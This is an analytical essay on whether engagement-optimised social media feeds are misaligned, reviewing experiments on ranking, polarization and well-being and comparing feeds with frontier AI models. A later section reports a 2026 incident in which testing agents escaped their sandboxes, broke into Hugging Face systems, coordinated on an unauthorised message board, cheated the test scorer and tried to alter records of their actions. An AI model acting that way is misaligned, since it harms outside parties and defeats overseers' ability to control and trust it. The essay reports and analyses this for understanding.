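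Recent systems vary in how far ahead they plan. *RecoMind* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with a policy that considered one step at a time, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and views lasting at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The system planned only within a single session, which leaves little time to change a user's political views.

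The Chinese video company Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to build lasting relationships between viewers and the people they watch. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test in late 2024 on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper calls a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant and equates it with millions more active users. That is hard to believe, since 0.02% of a billion people is 200,000.

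Pinterest, where people save pictures and links called Pins, has trained for return visits more directly. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model trained on whether people come back to a Pin up to seven days after saving it. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by roughly 1 to 1.4%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to Pinterest's home feed. The company ran tests of three to four weeks and judged them partly by how many people used the site each day, week and month.

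These reports show that some large platforms now reward systems for what users do later and that this increases use, but not whether the systems have learned to change anyone. A person who returns to a saved recipe on Sunday may just want to cook it. Weekly retention could rise because the feed suits people better or because they have come to want more of what it offers, and the figure would look the same either way. In 2022 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the later gains in watching and retention do not measure it either.

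### Whether A/B tests can select for influence

A/B tests can favour effects that no model was trained to produce, so they could select for influence on users even if every model on the platform is myopic. Suppose the polarising post in the worked example draws more replies than the moderate one, and an operator tests a heavier weight on replies, which puts the polarising post first. The old version wins by 0.5 clicks to 0.3 if staff count only clicks on the first post, but the new version wins by 8.4 to 5.0 if they count clicks over ten posts.

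Krueger and colleagues' outer loop worked in much the same way, but they tested population-based training, which selects more strongly than A/B testing. It repeatedly copies the winners' learned parameters and settings during training. An A/B test usually compares a few versions that engineers designed for reasons other than influencing users, so influence on users affects the result only if it happens to differ between versions.

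On the other hand, operators act on very small differences. If a version of the recommender raises retention by 0.02% by changing users far too slightly for anyone to notice, a company that values that gain could adopt it, and then do the same with the next version. But a test of a few weeks will miss slower changes in users, just as it misses slow harms.

Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, context swapping, would mean moving users between versions during the test. Learners in their experiments took turns in different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from its own actions. If the operator reassigned users every day, people whom the new version had polarised would click more on whichever version they had next, and the new version would lose most of its advantage. The operator would also be unable to measure retention, which was the purpose of the test. Swapping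 worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated it there, it slowed learning at first but then made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests eventually drifted further.

A more practical check would be to survey a sample of users in both groups about their opinions and interests before and after the test. A version that retained more users and also shifted their political opinions would deserve closer study. Because the operator assigns users to versions at random, it could attribute the difference in opinions to the ranking, but it still wouldn't know whether the shift in opinions had caused the rise in retention.

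### Which preferences count

All of this assumes that one can tell when a user has been well served, which is harder if the feed changes the standard by which the user judges it. Carroll and colleagues work through this problem in their 2024 paper with a user named Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy posts. Bob now rates each such post at −100, but once he believes in conspiracies, he will rate each at +100. Suppose that not showing him a conspiracy post scores 0, and that the system chooses three posts.

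Three conspiracy posts are worth −300 if Bob judges them all by his initial preferences, so the system should show none. They are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if he judges each post by his preferences at the time, so the system should show all three. They are worth 300 if he judges them all by the preferences he ends up with. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to the second method, since they count each click when it occurs. Such a system can therefore gain by changing Bob's preferences in ways he would not have wanted beforehand.

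Keeping to Bob's initial preferences fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins. The system would then keep him one, and would try to bring him back if he began to have doubts. Following initial preferences can also lead people into lives they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would be miserable as one. A system that followed his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one. A myopic objective does not solve the problem either, since it favours clickbait.

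The numbers also don't show whether an influence is bad. If the posts were opera recordings, and Bob found opera tedious at first but came to love it, many people would consider the same scores a success. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story can reverse people's judgement of an influence, even when the mathematics stays the same.

This complicates the idea that a feed should serve people's reflective preferences. Stray and colleagues recommended relying on considered, retrospective judgements, and a month's reflection does correct for impulse. But the user who reflects is one the feed has already changed. Someone whom a feed has radicalised may calmly and sincerely approve of it. Carroll and colleagues see a similar risk in training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, because the models can learn to flatter the raters.

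They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious lets a system influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would be at least as well off, by that version's own preferences, as without the system. This resembles Korinek and Balwit's standard for society, with one person's possible selves in place of the citizens, and it has the same problem with disagreement. When the selves disagree as sharply as Bob's do, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

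Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend who takes Bob to the opera also changes him, but the friend can explain the purpose beforehand and Bob can refuse. A system trained to increase next week's visits gives him no such notice, and its operator may not know that it is changing him.

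## What experiments show about the effects of ranking

A feed could serve people poorly, and even change their tastes, without doing much harm. The fourth premise of the argument that feeds are misaligned is that optimising for engagement causes harm that another ranking would avoid. Since 2020, researchers have tested this premise on several platforms by randomly assigning people to different feeds and surveying them afterwards.

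Most of these researchers have looked for an effect on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55.

### What an experiment has to isolate

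Suppose people who use X for an hour a day dislike their political opponents more than people who never open it. The ranking might be responsible, but the heavy users may instead follow people who write angry posts, which they would see in any order. They may also have joined X looking for an argument, or their time on the platform may replace time with neighbours who vote differently.

Experiments in which people stop using a platform can't separate these causes because they remove all of them at once. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. About half of that reduction came from answers to a question about what news people had seen. Even a clear drop in hostility would have shown an effect of using Facebook, not of how Facebook ranks posts.

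To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers keep everyone on the platform and change only the feed. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their habits, their politics and the accounts they follow, and all of them draw on the same supply of posts. To measure changes in opinion, researchers also need real users. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used fake accounts, so it found partisan differences in what TikTok recommended but could not measure their effect on opinions.

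Few experiments change only the order of posts. Moving someone from a ranked feed to a chronological one also removes posts from accounts they don't follow, and people tend to spend less time on the chronological feed. The findings also apply only to the two feeds compared. If a chronological feed is no better than a ranked one, some third ranking might still be better than both, and the fourth premise requires only that one such ranking exist.

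### Switching the ranking off and on

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test, which took place during the 2020 US election. Working with researchers at Meta, the team studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December. Some users got a chronological feed, and the rest kept the usual ranking.

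People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, according to Princeton SPIA's summary, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). On Facebook, they saw less uncivil and hateful content and more content from moderate friends, but also about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their affective polarization, issue polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarization, so the average effect over those months was probably no larger than that.

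The same team removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Facebook's own researchers had complained that reshares carried a lot of misinformation, and removing them reduced what users saw from untrustworthy sources. But it did not reduce polarization, and users knew less about the news afterward. Princeton SPIA explains that more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

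These results count against the idea that returning to chronological order would have made Facebook users less hostile. They are weaker evidence against the fourth premise, because a chronological feed is a poor example of what another ranking could do. Tech Policy Press points out that Facebook's supply of posts only makes sense with some ranking, since a purely chronological feed would include every post from every group a person had joined. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* reports that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Anyone who blames polarization on like-minded content should therefore have expected the chronological feed to make it worse.

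The ranked feed in the study may have been unusual too. Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, and Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes affected the comparison. If the changes removed much of the worst material from the control group's ranked feed, that feed would have looked better than it ordinarily was. The objection mainly concerns what people saw, but a smaller difference between the feeds would also make any effect on attitudes harder to find. Meta had agreed not to restrict the findings, and the academics had the final say over the writing, but they did not control the ranking they were studying.

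Between July and September 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested how X users were affected by switching the ranked feed on and by switching it off. About three-quarters of participants already used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and the others had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. They then compared people who were switched with people who kept their original feed, separately for the 1,206 who started with the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started with the ranked one.

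The table gives the effects in standard deviations. All but the last two effects in the middle column are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none in the right-hand column are.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
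| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Low well-being | +0.033 | +0.010 |

Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. Among people who started with a chronological feed, 11.7% of those given the ranked feed followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so the effect of following them lasts after the ranking is switched off. After the experiment, people who had been given the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. People who have used the ranked feed for years may likewise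 still see much of what it recommended after switching it off.

People who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default. In this study they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The researchers reweighted the groups to account for these differences and got similar results, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control. They also concluded that dropout could not explain the results.

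The shift in opinion is good evidence that ranking can influence people, but it is harder to say whether the shift harmed them. A conservative might think the users had become better informed. A critic could object that the users hadn't asked for a feed that would change their politics, but that objection is about consent and would apply equally if they had moved to the left.

It is also unclear whether optimising for engagement caused the shift. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, as one would expect if engagement determined the ranking. But Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. An owner could produce the same result by deliberately making the ranking favour right-wing content, and the ranking would then be working as he intended. They cite earlier research which found that Twitter's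 ranking already favoured such content when it was introduced in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. Deliberate changes by Musk are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Changing which posts people see

Switching a ranking on or off changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Changing only one kind of post is a more precise test.

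*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. Each installed a browser extension that sent the feed to a language model before displaying it. The model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of these, which was about one post in ten.

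The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment it moved flagged posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. The day after the experiment ended, these participants rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a second experiment the extension added flagged posts that matched the participants' own politics, raising exposure by 23%, and ratings of the other party fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the later version in *Science*, also gives a shift of about two points in each direction.

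Oddly, adding a quarter more hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. The added posts, which people would otherwise never have seen, may have been especially provoking. But both confidence intervals start near zero, and one extends to more than four degrees and the other to nearly five, so the true effects could differ a good deal, and their direction is more certain than their size.

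The first of these experiments fits the fourth premise closely. It compares X's own ranking with an alternative that people could use on the same platform, and the alternative led to less hostility. It doesn't establish whether the hostile posts were in people's feeds because X's ranking pursued engagement. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker might therefore raise hostile posts mainly because they are about politics.

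*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects occur over a longer period and on other platforms. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of participants who used these sites on a desktop computer. Of the 9,386 people analysed, 2,729 kept the platforms' rankings, and the others received one of five alternatives designed to favour more constructive or informative posts.

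Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt warmer towards the other side and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. But the alternatives had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. They also slightly reduced reports of good experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

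The result for polarization only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had registered ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still have been about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because all five alternatives changed polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect of similar size. The fall in responses from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last is a concern, although people in the different groups dropped out at similar rates.

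Researchers in these studies could not see how the platforms ranked posts. William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and his colleagues avoided this problem by building their own feeds on Bluesky, which lets anyone design one. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes how they randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement. Another reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking favours most, regardless of what they posted, and the third was chronological.

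After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other party. This false belief about other people is a different kind of harm from becoming hostile oneself. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of earlier research, similarly suggests that digital media may increase perceived polarization more than actual polarization.

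People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts but underestimated how much others tolerated toxic language, so not every misperception made the network seem worse. Brady suspects that they also saw the angry replies and took them as disapproval. They reacted to divisive posts no more than other participants did, and hardly anyone in the study reacted to such posts at all. A small group did most of the posting and reacting, and the engagement feed showed the results to everyone else. People whose feed reduced this group's influence said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

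The researchers wrote the engagement ranking themselves, so they knew what it optimised. Their experiment is therefore the most direct evidence that optimising for engagement, rather than some other property of a company's ranking, can cause a harm. But their ranker only imitates the large platforms' rankers, which may have different effects.

### YouTube and radicalisation

Public concern about YouTube centres on radicalisation, the idea that its recommendations lead people by small steps from ordinary political videos to extremist ones. A viewer's history cannot show whether this happens, because someone who watched increasingly extreme videos may have followed recommendations, searched for the videos, or arrived from another site.

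Counterfactual bots, which are programs that watch videos automatically, can separate these explanations. Researchers make several bots repeat a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube treats them all as similar viewers. One bot then keeps copying the person, while the others follow YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. If the person's next 100 videos include 30 extreme ones, while the bots that follow recommendations watch only 20, the person's own choices have added ten extreme videos to what the recommender alone would have led to.

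Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) summarise this research in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. The bot experiments found that YouTube steered people with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. Other recent audits found no "rabbit holes" leading to extremism and only very mild ideological narrowing, though people chose extreme videos when YouTube offered them. Researchers still disagree about whether the recommendations lean left or right.

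These findings are hard to reconcile with Russell's suggestion that recommenders have learned to make people more extreme, at least for the version of YouTube that researchers audited. They can't show what an older version did, and they don't show that recommendations are harmless to the small minority who watch most of the far-right videos. A recommender can supply such videos without having created the taste for them, and a different ranking could leave them out.

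Bots can show what people would have seen, but not how seeing it would have affected their opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an imitation of YouTube that gave slanted recommendations, and found little effect. Stray and colleagues warn that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real use. People in such a study watch briefly, at a researcher's request, and know they can return to their usual videos afterwards.

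### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking did not increase affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues compared it with a feed that left out nearly all the hostile posts, and found that this feed reduced polarization. These findings can both be true, because people who follow politicians and activists see hostile posts in a chronological feed too. X's ranking could therefore be about as polarizing as a chronological feed and still be more polarizing than a feed designed to avoid hostility.

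Experiments have found mixed effects from showing partisans more content from the other side. Piccardi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which this exposure reduced polarization, as well as Bail and colleagues' finding that it can increase it. Such exposure includes both thoughtful articles by opponents and insults from them, so an experiment that changes the amount without regard to tone may average a good effect with a bad one.

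The X experiment suggests that ranking has lasting effects on whom people follow. If so, the 2020 Facebook experiment may have been unable to detect them, because it only switched ranking off for people who had already used ranked feeds for years. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a conjecture until an experiment also switches ranking on for Facebook or Instagram users who have not been using it.

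The longer experiment did not find a much larger effect than the shorter one. On X, removing hostile posts changed feelings within a week. People asked while they were scrolling rated the other party 3.24 degrees warmer than the control group did, and by the day after the experiment the difference was 2.11 degrees. The five alternative rankings had an effect of similar size after several months, though it should have been much larger if the influence of a ranking simply accumulated. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months, which suggests that the effect in the longer study had probably levelled off. People may still acquire opinions and habits over years in ways that no six-month study would detect.

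The experiments also measured different outcomes. In the X experiment, views on current issues changed, but partisanship and affective polarization did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. A survey limited to feelings towards the parties would have missed the main result. Philine Widmer, another of the researchers, said in PsyPost that the effects on opinion were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

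Some of the disagreement is only apparent. The Facebook study reported no significant effect on polarization, while the five alternative rankings had a significant effect of 0.027 standard deviations. That is slightly less than the smallest effect the Facebook study could reliably detect, so the two findings are compatible. Both suggest that changing one person's feed for a few months has a very small average effect on polarization.

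Stray and colleagues compare their effect with the long-term trend. The gap between how Americans feel about the two parties has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. That is only 6% of the total increase of about 24 degrees, much of which came before feeds existed. The experiments support the claim that a different ranking would make people slightly less hostile, but not the claim that ranking is the main reason Americans dislike one another's parties.

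It is also debatable how much harm a small change in hostility does. Stray and colleagues acknowledge research that finds little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic behaviour or political violence. Their own experiment reduced affective polarization but did not detectably reduce support for partisan violence.

### Mental health

Concern about mental health is usually about social media as a whole. Stray and colleagues cite a study that repeatedly asked Twitter users how they felt during the day and linked use of the platform to short-term drops in well-being. The study concerns use rather than ranking, and it is correlational, so people may have opened the app because they already felt low. Even an experiment that made people happier by getting them off a platform would not show that ranking had made them unhappy, because leaving also ends messages from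 strangers, lost sleep and comparisons with other people's holidays.

The ranking experiments provide little evidence that ranking causes lasting changes in well-being. On X, switching ranking on or off had no significant effect on well-being over seven weeks, although people who had it switched on used the platform more. The five alternative rankings had no detectable effect on well-being either.

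There is better evidence that ranking affects how people feel while they scroll. When Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts and surveyed people within the feed, anger was 5.05 points lower than in the control group on a 100-point scale, and sadness was 3.68 points lower. Adding hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. By the day after the experiment, none of these emotions differed significantly between the groups, so the effects were probably short-lived. Half an hour of avoidable anger every day is still bad for people, even if it never makes them ill.

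Ranking might also harm people indirectly, by keeping them on a platform longer. The study of five alternatives could not test this properly, because average use of each platform changed by less than half a minute a day. A fair test would need to use a ranking that reduced use substantially, and to measure sleep and mood as well as politics.

These averages may hide serious effects on a few people. If a ranking lowered the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, which none of these studies could detect. The studies also provide very little evidence about teenagers, who are the focus of much of the public debate. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, and the two browser-extension studies recruited only adults.

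### Creators and people outside the experiment

All of these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users, so the people who write the posts have no reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues point out that this kept the Facebook and Instagram study from measuring how a ranking affects people indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of post and so changing what creators produce.

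Suppose that a fifth of all posts on a platform are hostile. A chronological feed of 50 posts contains 10 hostile ones and a ranked feed of 50 contains 15, so an experiment comparing a group of users on each feed would find that the ranking adds 5. Now suppose that hostile posts are this common only because the ranking has rewarded them for years, and would otherwise make up a tenth of all posts. If the operator moved everyone to a chronological feed, each person would eventually see 5 hostile posts instead of 15. The ranking's full effect is therefore 10 posts. The experiment measures only half of it because the ranking has already changed what people post, which affects both groups.

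BuzzFeed and the Polish and Spanish parties said they felt this kind of pressure after Facebook's 2018 change. In the X experiment, the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. Differences that large can give editors who see them a strong incentive to sound more like activists, though the experiment did not track whether any editors did.

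Stray and colleagues expect that their alternatives would reduce polarization further if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators would have more reason to be constructive and people who had become less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with their friends. Their extension also didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking for much of the day. These are good reasons to think the experiment understates the effect of exposure, but the prediction about creators is untested. Creators might learn to produce posts that a classifier scores as compassionate without being any kinder. A chronological feed could also turn out worse than the experiments suggest if everyone had it, because it would reward whoever posted most often.

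The surveys include only people who use the platform. A voter in Poland who had never opened Facebook could still hear a politician repeat an attack that had done well on Facebook. Journalists who find stories on X write for readers who don't use it. If ranking changes what politicians say and what newspapers cover, it affects both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them will not reveal this effect.

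Researchers can look for such effects by studying what happens when a platform changes its ranking for everybody, but then they have no control group. This is one reason why the rise in insults on Spanish political pages is such weak evidence against Facebook's 2018 change. An operator could get better evidence by changing the ranking only in randomly chosen regions, each containing creators and most of their audience. It would need many regions, since each would count as little more than a single participant. Creators with a national audience would still respond to both rankings at once.

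## How aligning a feed differs from aligning a frontier model

The effects that experiments have traced to ranking are mostly small and spread over a very large number of people. Many alignment researchers worry instead about a highly capable AI system that pursues aims nobody gave it and that people can no longer control. They are thinking mainly of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software and operate computers.

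*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals called "alignment". Task reliability means that a system does what its developers intend. Social judiciousness means that it doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover avoidance means that it doesn't steer the world towards outcomes people would reject, and researchers who hold this ideal mostly have future systems in mind. The paper puts addictive or polarising recommenders under social judiciousness. It dates the phrase "AI alignment" to research on takeover around 2016, so critics of feeds borrowed a term coined for a different danger.

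### Agents that exceeded their scope

A small-scale example of that danger occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that work through a task by issuing commands, each in an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the isolation, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says one of the main reasons the agents did this was to cheat on the test.

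Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents used a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

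### Objectives, actions and oversight

An operator can read much of a feed's objective in a file. For example, an engineer can lower the weight on replies and work out which posts will move in the ranking. The metrics staff use to judge their tests are another part of the objective, and people wrote those down too.

A feed's faults usually follow from what its operator asked for, whereas a frontier model may also have learned to do things that do not raise its score. The model's developers do not write its goals as a formula. They train it on text, people's ratings of its answers and tasks that software grades, and they find out what it has learned by testing it. OpenAI found that during one training run a model increasingly searched its surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training reinforced the habit. In the July tests, the attack on Hugging Face did not raise the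 agents' scores, because most of them had already obtained the answer by cheating and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got it. An engineer could not have predicted the attack from the scoring rule.

A ranker also has a narrower range of actions than a frontier model acting as an agent. It can fill the first ten places in a feed from 1,500 candidates in more than 10³¹ ways, but each is a list of existing posts. It cannot send a message or log in to another computer, whereas an agent can combine commands into actions that nobody listed beforehand.

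But a feed has greater reach than a frontier model. A contributor to *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, a 2020 discussion among effective altruists, pointed out that Facebook's software could show any post to any of 3 billion people. An AI agent would have to break into a system to reach that many people.

To resist oversight, a system first needs some information about being overseen. X's ranking model receives a user's history and a candidate post, and nothing in that input describes the engineers who test it, so it can't behave well during an audit and badly afterwards. A recommender trained over many steps might learn user tampering, but could do so without representing its overseers. In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post, one of the two argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can already carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective.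 A critic replied that most such systems are better understood as repeating what worked in the past.

Some of the July agents read the published paper describing their test, and agents discussed how the scorer would judge them and looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. Yet Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is good evidence that models can understand an evaluation and interfere with it, but much weaker evidence for deceptive alignment, in which a system hides a long-term aim until people can no longer stop it.

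### Who is harmed, and how anyone can tell

Suppose a feed's ranking makes a billion people angry for one extra minute a day. That adds up to about 1,900 years of anger daily, though hardly any of those people could name the post responsible. Researchers have to compare thousands of users to detect such an effect. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face took days, and investigators could read in the transcripts what individual agents had done.

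Feeds may also contribute to sudden and extreme harm. *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, a forum post, cites Amnesty International's finding that Facebook's systems sometimes promoted hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. More than 700,000 people fled the country. The post doesn't estimate how much of the violence would have happened if Facebook had ranked posts differently. Frontier models can also cause harm slowly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that they may be immediately useful while gradually weakening people's thinking, relationships and control over their own lives.

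People disagree far more about what a feed should do than about the worst failures of frontier models. Almost everyone would agree that OpenAI's agents should have stayed out of Hugging Face's servers, so the attack fails even the weak standard of social alignment, which rules out only what society generally rejects. People can also object to an AI takeover without a theory of the good society. A feed, however, has to choose among legitimate interests. Spotify, for example, must satisfy both listeners and musicians. Stray and colleagues report that it called a playlist fair if its artists differed in popularity, but a listener who wants only hits could reasonably object. Similar disputes arise when a frontier model answers political questions, but its developer can work on keeping agents in their sandboxes without settling those disputes.

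Testing a feed means finding out how it affects people. For this, Stray and colleagues, a group that included specialists in political science, psychology and law, turned to social science measurement techniques in their 2022 paper. Testers of a frontier model want to know what it can do and whether it follows its instructions. They can run the same task a thousand times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a population of users. However, their results are useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test, and the test itself can be dangerous. In July, OpenAI reduced the safeguards to see what its models could do.

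### Whether capability makes the failure worse

A tolerable measure can become harmful when a more capable system optimises it. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the 2021 paper about recommender alignment, has also modelled what happens when an AI system learns a person's true goals only through proxies (Imbue, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, 2021).

A simple example shows how strength matters. Suppose a user sees 100 posts, e from entertainers and f from friends. She values both, but each additional post of one kind adds less than the last, so the feed is worth √e + √f to her. The operator measures only her enjoyment of the entertainers' posts, √e.

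| Entertainers' posts | Friends' posts | Operator's measure | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | 75 | 5 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A weak optimiser that raises the number of entertainers from 0 to 50 improves the feed. A stronger one that continues to 100 erases the whole improvement, even though the operator's measure rises throughout. The same could happen to a programmer who grades an AI agent's code by how many tests it passes and forgets to measure whether anyone can maintain it.

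Better models can also reduce a feed's harms, for instance by distinguishing a friend's joke from an insult. Jha and colleagues write that worries about takeover always concern misdirected competence, while social harms can come from either that or incompetence. Researchers can therefore disagree about improving a model. A language model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may not want it to become more competent without specific countermeasures. OpenAI reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable, which gives that worry some support.

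### What stops an operator from correcting it

A platform can change its ranking weights, or go back to chronological order, whenever its managers choose. Facebook delayed the broader fix to its formula in 2020 because of concern about engagement, not because of a technical obstacle. Some effects outlast a correction. Users on X kept following the accounts that the ranking had led them to, and creators who have learned to write for one formula may take time to learn another.

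OpenAI was also able to intervene once it understood what was happening, by quarantining the main model and delaying training runs. But in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. A security alert finally prompted the investigation on 19 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators did not examine that claim because their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

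In both companies, some staff saw a problem before the organisation dealt with it. But a frontier model, unlike a feed, could also resist correction. The July agents' attempts to alter their records are a step in that direction, although Greenblatt and his colleagues saw no agent succeed in editing the original transcripts.

### A feed with a benevolent operator

Suppose a large social media platform were run by a charity that had all the money it needed, sold no advertisements and wanted only to do right by everyone the feed affects. It would have no reason to protect the engagement figures, so it could run tests for a year and keep a version that people use less.

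A charity running a feed still couldn't log whether a post was worth somebody's time, and the well-meaning operator in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could choose a bad feed for that reason. Feedback loops don't require a profit motive either. Lerman's example, the MusicLab chart, came from an academic experiment.

The charity would also have to decide between people who want different things. Vendrov and Nixon point out that a system designed to reduce anger might suppress anger that people have good reason to feel, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. The critic in their comments imagined other failures. A feed that favoured posts that bridge divides might stop recommending news, because news usually divides people, and leave the public ignorant. If people could tell a feed in plain language what they wanted, many might ask for proof that the other side is terrible,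 and get it. Whatever the charity chose to show would also influence what people came to like, so the charity would still have to decide whether to judge the feed by their old preferences or their new ones.

These cases are speculative, but the critic drew a sensible conclusion from them. Altruists have an advantage over a company's staff where the company's incentives depart from what is good, but there is little reason to expect them to do better elsewhere. Replacing the operator might well have sped up Facebook's fix in 2020, but it would not have helped Facebook distinguish a good conversation from a quarrel in 2018.

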